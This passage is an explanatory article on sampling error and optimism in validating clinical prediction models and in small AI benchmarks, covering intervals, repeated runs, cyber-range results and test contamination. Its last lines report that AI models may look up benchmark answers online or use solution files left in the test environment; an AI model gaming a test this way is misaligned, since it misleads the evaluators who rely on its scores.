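| Shrinkage of at most 10% | 255 | 849 |
| Optimism of at most 0.05 in R², rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 89 | 295 |

The hypothetical team has 60 patients and would need 255. Solving the formula for $S$ with 60 patients gives about 0.68, so the team should expect to shrink its model's weights by about a third.

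The team could shrink the weights and carry on, but it would have to estimate the amount of shrinkage from the same 60 patients. Riley and colleagues warn that this estimate is often imprecise in small samples. It also tends to be too low when a model fits unusually well by luck.

A harder problem is that the team has to guess R² before it has a model. Riley and colleagues recommend a cautious guess, such as 15% of the maximum, which is 0.095 in the invented study. The required sample size depends heavily on this guess. *Development and internal–external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026), a study of coronary artery disease, had 2,067 patients and 32 candidate weights. The researchers assumed an R² of 0.15, which gave a minimum of 1,756 patients. Half that R² would have given 3,678. The formula also applies to regression, whereas machine-learning methods may need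 over ten times as many events per predictor, according to Riley and colleagues.

Alternatively, researchers can simulate the planned study at different sizes until the average shrinkage is acceptable. *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression* (2026) describes a version by Pavlou and colleagues that starts from an expected C-statistic instead of R².

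Many researchers don't calculate how many patients they need, although TRIPOD asks them to explain their sample size. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* (2023) cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### One patient, many models

*Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) describes a standard bootstrap procedure for the comparison suggested for the pancreatitis model, checking how much one patient's predicted risk depends on the sample. In the invented study, the patient over 70 with lymph-node spread has a predicted risk of 38%. To see how stable that figure is, the team draws at least 200 bootstrap samples and rebuilds the model on each, as in Harrell's correction. It then records the risk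 that each new model gives this patient, instead of calculating a C-statistic.

The first five models might give this patient risks of 22%, 51%, 35%, 64% and 29%, differing only because each model was trained on a different sample.

Riley and Collins first demonstrated the problem with simulated data, which let them draw new samples. They fitted 1,000 models, each to a different sample of 100 people, using one real predictor and ten that were unrelated to the outcome. For one person whose true risk was about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

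They then applied the bootstrap to the heart-attack data that Steyerberg and colleagues had used to compare internal validation methods. With 300 patients, 21 deaths and seven predictors, when the original model predicted 50%, the bootstrap models' predictions ranged from about 10% to 80%. With all 40,830 patients, the bootstrap predictions differed from the original ones by only 0.27 percentage points on average.

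Individual predictions were still unstable at the minimum sample size, which was 752 patients for the same seven predictors. Patients with an original risk of 40% had a 95% range of about 20% to 60%, while the C-statistic ranged only from about 0.74 to 0.79. Models that ranked patients about equally well overall could therefore give the same patient very different risks. Riley and Collins explain that the minimum is designed to stabilise the average risk and the overall distribution of risks, not each person's prediction.

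Such a range does not always affect treatment. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (2026), a child with a predicted risk of 20% had a 95% range of 10% to 30%. The researchers counted any risk above 8% as high, so the child would be in the high-risk group anywhere in that range. A narrow range does not prove that a prediction is accurate, because the bootstrap models could all have the same flaw, such as leaving out an important predictor.

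Since 2024, Riley and others have developed sample size calculations that target the precision of individual risk estimates. Their more general framework works with any modelling method. The team planning a study supplies a plausible reference model and a realistic set of patients, simulates many studies of a given size, and fits the planned type of model in each. It can then choose a size that gives, say, an 80% chance of acceptable performance. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) addresses incomplete records.

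### How many patients to measure performance

For accuracy, the calculation is the confidence interval formula turned around. To measure an accuracy $a$ to within a margin $m$, a study needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

patients. For an accuracy of 85% and a margin of 5 points, this is 3.84 × 0.1275/0.0025, or 196 patients. Halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the number to 784. These figures apply to a finished model tested on new patients; cross-validation usually adds uncertainty from the training data.

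Accuracy uses every patient, but other measures depend mainly on the patients with the rarer outcome. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points, a study needs 62 deaths. That takes 310 patients if 20% of them die, and 3,100 if 2% die.

This is the reasoning behind an older rule for external validation: at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the C-statistic and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve. A simulation by Ewout Steyerberg shows what the rule achieves. Steyerberg, in *Validation in prediction research* (2018), simulated 100,000 validations at each sample size, with events in 30% of patients. For a true C-statistic of 0.8, 95% of the estimates fell within these ranges:

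| Patients | Events | 95% range of the C-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.43 to 1.00 |
| 333 | 100 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 1,667 | 500 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

One hundred events therefore measure this C-statistic to within about 0.05. That is often good enough, but the same number of events can be far too few for calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, instead calculate the sample size for each measure from the expected event rate, the model's expected performance and the spread of its predicted risks. Their example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% are expected to do:

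| Measure | Target width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed events divided by predicted events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| C-statistic | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Net benefit at a 30% threshold, rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The study needs 949 patients, whereas the 100-event rule would require only 233. Riley and colleagues compared the two sizes by simulating validations of a perfectly calibrated model. With 233 patients (100 events), the observed frequency at a given predicted risk varied by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range. With 949 patients (408 events), it varied by 5 to 15 points. Narrowing the interval for the calibration slope to a width of 0.2 would have required 2,137 patients and made the calibration curves only slightly more precise, so they considered 949 a sensible compromise.

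Studies of rare outcomes need many more patients. Mechanical heart valves fail in 1.8% of patients, and *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) calculates that validating a model to predict these failures takes at least 9,835 patients, including 177 with failures. Calibration slope again determined the minimum.

These calculations treat the expected performance as known, although it usually comes from an earlier, smaller study. Suppose a team expects an accuracy of 85% and recruits 196 patients to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If the true accuracy is 75%, the margin will be about 6 points, and the team would have needed 289 patients to meet its target. A Bayesian calculation, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues published in 2026, assigns a probability to each plausible level of performance. The team can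 then choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% probability of meeting the target. For net benefit, the team can instead use the method to assess whether more patients would be likely to change the decision to use the model.

### Whose uncertainty is it?

The usual validation study takes the model as fixed and counts only the uncertainty from the validation sample. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, add the uncertainty from fitting the model to a limited sample. Let $Q$ be the estimated performance, such as a C-statistic. Its variance divides into

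$$\text{total variance of } Q = \sigma_M^2 + \sigma_V^2$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ comes from the model and $\sigma_V^2$ from the validation sample. To calculate them, researchers draw thousands of sets of weights that are compatible with the development data. They apply each set to the validation patients and record both the performance and its ordinary sampling variance. The variance of the performance figures is $\sigma_M^2$, and the average of the sampling variances is $\sigma_V^2$.

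Sadatsafavi and colleagues tried this on the same heart-attack data. They fitted a model with six predictors to 1,231 patients in one region, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 patients in another, 95 of whom died.

| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Model's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
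| C-statistic | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

The shares differ because changing the weights affects each measure differently. Making all the weights 20% larger changes the calibration slope but not the C-statistic, which depends only on how the model ranks the patients. The Brier score depends heavily on which patients happen to die, and estimating the weights better doesn't remove that chance variation.

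The shares also show where more data would help. Estimating the Brier score more precisely mainly requires validating the model on more patients, while a larger development sample would help more with the calibration slope. For net benefit, which sample to enlarge depends on the threshold, because the model's share falls from 58% at a 2% threshold to 26% at 10%.

A hospital may not need to consider this extra uncertainty, because it will use one fixed set of weights, for which the usual interval is appropriate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept this but argue that a guideline committee also needs to know how strong the evidence behind the model is. Developers often update models, and a new version could perform quite differently even if the validation study was large. The wider interval is therefore most useful for deciding whether to invest in a model or develop it further. Their example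 still leaves out some uncertainty, because they fixed the predictors and the type of model in advance.

### Should a small study set patients aside?

Major medical journals now generally expect evidence from outside the development sample, according to Steyerberg. He thinks small studies should not try to provide it by setting aside some patients at random, although that is the easiest way. His example is a leukaemia study that fitted a model to 44 patients and tested it on ten. Three of the ten relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. Steyerberg calls a test this small "merely window-dressing". In his simulations of such tests, a model with a true C-statistic of 0.8 separated the patients perfectly 15% of the time and did worse than chance 5% of the time.

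Setting patients aside also damages the model. In one experiment by Riley and Collins, the predictions of a random forest fitted to 752 patients changed by an average of 1.9 points between bootstrap samples. When they fitted it to only 452 patients and used the other 300 to recalibrate its risks, the average change rose to 4.5 points. Part of the increase came from the recalibration, which was unstable with 300 patients.

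Steyerberg recommends cross-validation or the bootstrap instead. He also wants researchers to describe small studies as exploratory, since these studies can't be expected to produce a model ready for the clinic.

The usual argument for external validation is that resampling can't detect failure in a new setting. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, call external validation essential and give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying after heart surgery. Its predictions became steadily less accurate as patients and surgical practice changed, until predicted mortality was more than double the observed figure. Reanalysing data from the original patients could not have revealed this, because the changes came later.

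Adam Chekroud and colleagues provided more direct evidence in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024). They used machine learning and data from several independent clinical trials to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs. The models were highly accurate within the trial used to develop them, but no better than chance in the others. Overfitting could explain this drop, but so could differences between trials in how the predictors relate to the outcome. Training models on several trials together and testing them on the one left out did not improve the predictions. More training data should have reduced overfitting, so differences between the trials probably explain much of the failure.

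This is a strong argument for external validation but not for random splitting. Patients set aside at random come from the same clinic and period as the rest, so testing on them would have missed the problems with EuroSCORE and the schizophrenia models too. Steyerberg himself considers external validation of adequate size essential. He calls for abolishing "independent validation" in one line of his paper's summary box, but the abstract and main argument are about random splitting.

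His own example, the Mammaprint test, also supports external validation. The test uses the activity of 70 genes to predict the course of breast cancer. The original study, with 78 patients for development and 19 for validation, found that high-risk patients had 18 times the risk of low-risk ones. The ratio was 5.1 in a later study of 295 women and 2.4 in a trial with 6,693, a drop that the validation on 19 patients had not indicated.

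When a dataset covers several hospitals, a team can use each hospital as a fold in cross-validation. This measures how much performance varies between hospitals, and the team can still fit the final model to all the patients. The invented team has only one clinic, so it should follow Steyerberg's advice and leave external validation to a later study. At the same death rate, that study would need 500 patients to include 100 deaths. With only 60 patients, its interval for the C-statistic would be about as wide as the original study's, 0.64 to 0.96, so a disappointing result could easily be due to chance.

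## Sampling error in AI evaluations with few test items

Suppose a developer tests an AI model on 60 items, such as programming tasks or science questions, and the model solves 51 of them. Its score is 85%, the same as the invented team's cross-validated accuracy. The items correspond to the patients, and the AI model, already trained on other data, corresponds to the fitted prognostic model.

Evaluations this small are common because good items are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives several examples. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and CLT for the central limit theorem, which justifies the simplest confidence intervals.) One set of 510 legal contracts with expert labels cost an estimated $2 million. A benchmark built from machine-learning competitions has 75 tasks, and a mathematics contest that developers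 often cite has 15 problems.

### What carries over from patients to items

The binomial calculation for prognostic models also applies to AI evaluations whose items are independent draws from a larger pool. For 60 such items, 51 correct answers give a 95% Wilson interval of 74% to 92%, the same as 51 correct predictions for 60 patients. The sample size formula for testing a finished model also applies, so measuring an accuracy of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes 196 items.

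The extra variance that fitting adds in cross-validation does not arise here, because a single AI model answers all 60 items and would be the same if the items were different. The terms for each case's effect on training in O'Connell and Speiser's formula are therefore zero. The simulation in which the true variance was 2.65 times the usual estimate does not apply, nor does Bengio and Grandvalet's proof that cross-validation has no unbiased variance estimate. If the items are independent, the sample variance of the 60 scores, divided by 60, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of their mean.

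For cross-validation, the Wilson interval usually gives only a minimum width, but it can be the right width for an AI model that answers each item once. Calculations of how many patients are needed to fit a model don't apply to the AI evaluation, because its 60 items are used only to test the model.

| Source of uncertainty | 60 patients, cross-validated | 60 items, finished AI model |
|---|---|---|
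| Which cases the test happens to include | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting on a limited sample | Yes | No |
| Random split into folds | Yes | No |
| Different answers to the same case | No, for a logistic regression | Yes, for most AI models |
| Cases that resemble each other | Several records from one patient | Several questions about one text |

The fourth row applies to AI models but not to a fitted logistic regression, which gives the same patient the same predicted risk every time. Most AI models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next.

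### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

For the prognostic model, it was hard to say which fitted model the 85% described. When there is only one AI model, it is unclear which items the figure describes. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the fixed items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that could have been in the benchmark, meaning items similar to those it contains.

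Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy often have nearly the same estimate, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider. If the evaluation were repeated with the same items, the score would vary only because of randomness in the model's answers, and the interval for benchmark accuracy reflects only this variation. The interval for generalized accuracy also reflects the variation from using new items in each repetition, since some sets are easier than others.

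NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, shows the consequences for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a developer could truthfully claim that one model is better on these questions without having shown that it is better at questions of this kind.

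The developer might object that experts wrote the items deliberately rather than drawing them at random from a larger set. This objection holds when the items on the test are the only ones that matter. For example, a company may want to automate 60 particular monthly reports, or engineers may rerun the same 60 checks after every update to see whether something broke. The test is then a census, and if the model always gives the same answers, 85% is its exact accuracy on the list, with no sampling error.

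The objection fails when the claim goes beyond the items on the list, as in "the model solves 85% of graduate-level physics problems". If another 60 items, written by the same people to the same instructions, would have served just as well, the original items are a sample. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly distinguishes descriptive statistics, which summarize the collected data, from inference about the process that generated them.

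Neither the test items nor the patients were a random sample. The invented clinic's 60 patients were whoever came for treatment. In both cases, the interval accounts for chance variation between sets from the same process, but not for the difference between that process and real use.

### What mixed models assume

Keller and colleagues also propose a way to get narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. A generalized linear mixed model, in its simplest form, gives AI model $m$ an ability $a_m$ and item $i$ a difficulty $d_i$. The chance $p_{im}$ that the model solves the item then follows from

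$$\ln\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}} = a_m - d_i$$

A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of solving an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 2, and a 12% chance at difficulty 4. The evaluator uses all the models' answers to estimate their abilities and the spread of the item difficulties.

The narrower intervals require more assumptions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) lists them for a larger statistical model of the same family: item difficulties are normally distributed and independent of one another and of the AI models' abilities, and the effects add up on the log-odds scale. In the simple version, an item that is hard for one AI model is also hard for every other. Hardy and colleagues relax this with extra terms that let a particular AI model do unusually well or badly on a particular item.

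A benchmark of 50 easy items and 10 nearly impossible ones would violate the assumption that item difficulties are normally distributed, because its difficulties form two clumps. NIST notes that the assumptions of mixed models can be checked to some extent, but a few dozen items provide little data for such checks.

Keller and colleagues had more data, from 22 leading models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard a question was for the models, so a small benchmark balanced by those labels may not be balanced in difficulty for AI models.

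Knowing how other models did on each item can make a small test more informative. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six reference models ten times on each of 50 questions, then calculated where a new model most probably ranks among them. On 20 of the questions, two new models both scored 65%, with a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%. The ranking method could still distinguish them because it considered which questions each had solved.

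With 20 questions, the most likely rank had a probability of at least 65%, but with ten or fewer, the probabilities were spread over neighbouring ranks. These probabilities do not account for how the questions were chosen, and Xiao and colleagues had picked questions that separated earlier models well. The method also assumes that a new model's chance of answering each question correctly is halfway between those of the two reference models on either side of it, which may not hold for a model with unusual strengths.

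### Why repeated runs do not replace items

Running the model ten times on the same 60 items is usually easier than writing 540 new ones. Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving item $i$. If the model answers each of $n$ items $k$ times, the variance of the overall score is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ between items, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the run-to-run variance within an item. More runs shrink only the second term. This term is the whole variance for benchmark accuracy, because the items are fixed, but the variance for generalized accuracy also includes the first term.

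Suppose the model always solves 45 of the 60 items, never solves three, and solves the other 12 half the time. Its average is 85%, $\sigma_W^2$ is 12 × 0.25/60 = 0.05, and $\sigma_B^2$ is 0.0775. The standard errors are:

| Design | Answers | Generalized accuracy | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 items, one run | 60 | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |
| 60 items, ten runs | 600 | 3.7 points | 0.9 points |
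| 60 items, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 3.6 points | 0 |
| 600 items, one run | 600 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

An evaluator who treated the 600 answers from ten runs as 600 independent items would report a standard error of 1.5 points for generalized accuracy instead of 3.7. This is the same mistake as counting 600 brain recordings from 30 people as 600 people. The evaluator can avoid it by averaging the ten runs for each item and calculating the standard error from the 60 averages.

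The benefit of repeated runs depends on the items. In NIST's data, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, word problems about small tables and questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on any one question in the table group, but their results varied more between questions, so extra runs would help less with the table problems than with the logic problems.

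Repeated runs can also fail to show variation if the service returns stored replies instead of generating new ones. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had AI judges score the same answers three times. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies for this reason, so run-to-run variation appeared to be zero. Anand also examined 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation had been run more than once.

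When an AI judge scores the answers, it adds variance that more items can't remove. For example, a judge that favours one system's style may do so on every item. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, scores from two judges on 30 items were as reliable as scores from one judge on 77 items.

Hardy and colleagues found a similar limit for AI agents, which act through a scaffold: the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. They measure reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For $T$ tasks and $S$ scaffolds, it is

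$$\frac{V}{V + V_{\text{task}}/T + V_{\text{scaffold}}/S + V_{\text{rest}}/(TS)}$$

The numerator is the variance between models. The other terms are variance from some models suiting particular tasks, variance from some suiting particular scaffolds, and residual variance. Adding tasks does not reduce the scaffold term, $V_{\text{scaffold}}/S$. If that term were half as large as the variance between models, no number of tasks could raise reliability above 1/1.5, or 0.67.

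Nine of the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied have between 33 and 307 tasks, but only two or three scaffolds each. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was already 0.94 or higher. This is consistent with the wide intervals for small benchmarks because the combinations ranged from weak to strong, so most of the ranking was clear even where combinations with similar scores were hard to order.

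### Ten attempts at one cyber range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version that AISI tested in May succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

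The success rate doubled, but the 95% Wilson intervals are about 11% to 60% for the first version and 31% to 83% for the second. By Fisher's exact test, if the nine successes and 11 failures were divided at random into two groups of ten, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time. The later version may well be better, but these counts are weak evidence of it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 attempts per version for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

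Matching counts are also weak evidence that two models are equally capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed in exactly 3 of 10 attempts about 20% of the time, and one with a true rate of 50% would do so about 12% of the time.

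More attempts would narrow these intervals, but only for this one network. In the variance formula, $k$ is 10 and $n$ is 1, so the data can't show how success varies between networks. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version couldn't complete it, but the later version did in 3 of 10 attempts. Two networks are still too few to estimate a success rate for networks in general.

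AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which was 22 of 32 for the April version and 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts use more of the information in each attempt than success or failure alone. But one hard step can block everything after it, so ten attempts at 32 steps provide much less information than 320 independent items would. The shaded bands in AISI's chart show the lowest and highest attempt for each model. They can't be read as confidence intervals, because more attempts can only widen such a band, whereas a confidence interval narrows.

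In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models then beat both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

### Which interval to use for a small benchmark

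Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already urged developers to treat evaluations as experiments and report the uncertainty of their scores. For a share of correct answers, Miller recommended an interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer and colleagues agree that developers should report uncertainty but reject that interval for small benchmarks.

To test this by simulation, they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0% and 100%. For each one, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The simple 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the items, were also too narrow.

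The 92.5% coverage is an average over easy and difficult cases, so coverage can be lower in the difficult ones. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 98% gets every item right on a 60-item test about 30% of the time. The simple interval then shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true accuracy. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 60 correct answers produces only correct answers.

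The Wilson interval kept its nominal coverage at every sample size, as did a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats every accuracy as equally likely. For 51 correct answers out of 60, both intervals run from 74% to 92%.

The choice of interval matters more when accuracy is close to 100%. If a model solved 42 of the 43 problems in a mathematics benchmark, the simple interval would run from 93% to 102%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval would run from 88% to 99.6%. Bowyer and colleagues show that the simple method also produces impossible intervals on a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools.

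Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated the comparison in September 2026 to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package. The simulations used 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated evaluations for each combination of accuracy and size. Arawjo also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and took the score on the full benchmark as the truth. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy this often:

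| Items | Simple, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Simple, real data | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The simple interval does worse in Arawjo's simulations than in those of Bowyer and colleagues, probably because seven of the 12 accuracies are within 10 points of 0% or 100%. On the real benchmarks, it was nearly right at 100 items. The number of items the simple interval needs therefore depends on how close the score is to 0% or 100%. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, there is little reason to use the simple one.

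The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says the simulations only loosely informed this minimum. In them, false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing the ability to detect real differences. AISI's ten attempts would fall below the minimum. A Wilson interval for ten attempts is still valid, and its width shows how weak the evidence is.

### Items that come in groups

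All these intervals assume independent items, but many benchmarks include several questions about the same text or test several functions of the same program. A model that misreads a text will probably get more than one question about it wrong.

Suppose the 60 items are five questions on each of 12 texts, and scores on two questions about the same text have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the accuracy estimate is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times the binomial variance. The 60 items carry as much information as about 27 independent ones, which widens the Wilson interval from 74–92% to roughly 67–94%. If the model always got a text's five questions all right or all wrong, the 60 items would carry only as much information as 12 independent ones. Grouped items can widen an AI evaluation's interval about as much as overlapping training data can widen a cross-validated one, though for a different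 reason.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this correlation from the data. Let $y_i$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar y$ the overall accuracy and $N$ the number of items. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{\substack{i \ne j\\ \text{same group}}}(y_i-\bar y)(y_j-\bar y)$$

Two answers from the same group add a positive product to the sum if both are correct or both are wrong, and a negative product if only one is correct. The standard error therefore grows when the model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together.

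Bowyer and colleagues found that even with this correction, the clustered intervals missed the true accuracy too often on small benchmarks. With few groups, the correction is a rough estimate. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every size. Their simulated data came from the same kind of model that this method assumes, so the method may do less well on real benchmarks.

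### Comparing two models on the same items

Developers often care less about a model's score than about whether it beats another model. Suppose a second model solves 46 of the same 60 items, or 77%, against 51 for the first. Comparing the two intervals would ignore useful information, because both models were tested on the same easy and difficult items.

Suppose the two models differ on 13 items: the first model alone solves nine, and the second alone solves four. The other 47 items don't favour either model. If the models were equally good, each of the 13 items would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Thirteen tosses split 9 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 27% of the time. The exact p-value is therefore 0.27, and the five-item lead could easily be luck. This is the same test used to compare Model A with the rule that predicts survival for everyone.

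Pairing the items reduces the standard error of the 8-point difference to 5.9 points, from the 7.1 points obtained by treating the two scores as coming from separate sets of items. If the models continued to disagree at the same rate and in the same proportions, an evaluator would need about 240 items for an 80% chance of a significant result. Readers cannot run the paired test if a developer publishes only the two totals, because many different patterns of disagreement could produce scores of 51 and 46.

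Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for the interval around a paired difference, whereas Arawjo prefers an older formula by Bonett and Price. That formula adds one item to each type of disagreement before calculating a standard error. In the example, the counts become 10 and 5 out of 62, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4 to +20 points.

Arawjo's simulations support the older formula mainly in the worst cases. Its lowest coverage was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. It also produced fewer false positives (1.2% against 2.3%), but both rates were below the permitted 5%, and the Bayesian method detected real differences slightly more often (24% against 20%).

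The two papers also judge the methods differently. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that their Bayesian method uses as its prior, which favours that method on average across all cases. Arawjo included deliberately lopsided cases, such as one model winning nearly every disagreement, and gave weight to the worst result. A developer who compares two models once could defend either choice. Both papers advise against the bootstrap, which earlier guidance often recommended.

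### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, summarizes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to the model's results on many tasks. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $p$ is the model's chance of success, the curve is

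$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

The chance is 50% where $\log_2 t = a/b$. An error of 1 in $a/b$ therefore halves or doubles the horizon.

Nobody refits the AI model, but METR does fit a curve, and it needs tasks on both sides of the curve's midpoint to estimate that midpoint precisely. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or longer. Many tasks fall on either side of the midpoint when a model has a horizon of about an hour. If a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, however, the estimate depends mostly on those five, much as the invented prognostic model depends on 12 deaths among 60 patients.

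If such a model solved three of the five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would be 23% to 88%. Running it 20 times on each task would measure its performance on those five more precisely, but wouldn't show how it would do on other long tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within 15 percentage points takes 43 tasks. At 16 hours each, one person would need 688 hours to attempt them all once.

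## Optimism in AI evaluations when the model was not fitted to the test

The developer whose AI model solved 51 of 60 items has a good argument that the 85% contains no optimism. The model finished training before the developer ran the test, and by Efron's formula, a rule that existed before the test has no expected optimism. The score should therefore be like that of a finished prognostic model on 60 new patients, uncertain but right on average.

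The argument is correct if its premise holds. Nothing pushes the score upward if experts write the items after training ends and keep them private, and if the developer fixes one model and one prompt in advance and publishes the result whatever it is. But information about the items can still reach the model, the prompt or the decision about what to publish, and each of these faults has a counterpart in prognostic modelling:

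| AI evaluation | Prognostic model | What avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items or close copies in the training data | One patient's records in both training and test folds | New or private items |
| Prompts, tools and settings tuned on the reported items | Best tuning score reported as the accuracy | Separate items for tuning |
| Best of several versions or runs published | Best of ten pipelines published | Publishing all results, or retesting the winner on new items |

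### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, and many benchmarks are on the web with their answers. The training data can therefore include test items, or close copies of them, which is called contamination. A contaminated model can answer an item from memory, much as the rule in the brain-recording example scored well by copying the label of another recording from the same person.

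If a share $c$ of the items leaked, and the model solves a share $m$ of those and a share $a$ of the others, its score exceeds $a$ by $c(m-a)$. For example, if 24 of a test's 60 items leaked and the model solves all 24, plus 27 of the other 36, it scores 51 out of 60, or 85%, but its accuracy on unseen items is only 75%. The optimism is 0.4 × (1 − 0.75), or 10 percentage points.

An evaluator who knows which items leaked can test whether leakage raised the score. If it made no difference, all nine errors would fall among the 36 clean items less than 1% of the time. Milder contamination is much harder to detect in a small benchmark. If six items had leaked and the model had solved them all, the optimism would be under 2 points, and all nine errors would fall among the other items by chance about 36% of the time.

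Finding out which items leaked into the training data is usually the harder part. Developers can search that data for long runs of words that also occur in a test item, but this misses translations and rewordings. Outsiders rarely have the data, but they can give the model the first half of an item and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. They can also compare the model's accuracy on old items with its accuracy on new ones written to the same instructions, which works only if the new items are equally hard.

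Leakage can also happen during the test. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that models may search for benchmark answers online or find solution files left in the test environment.

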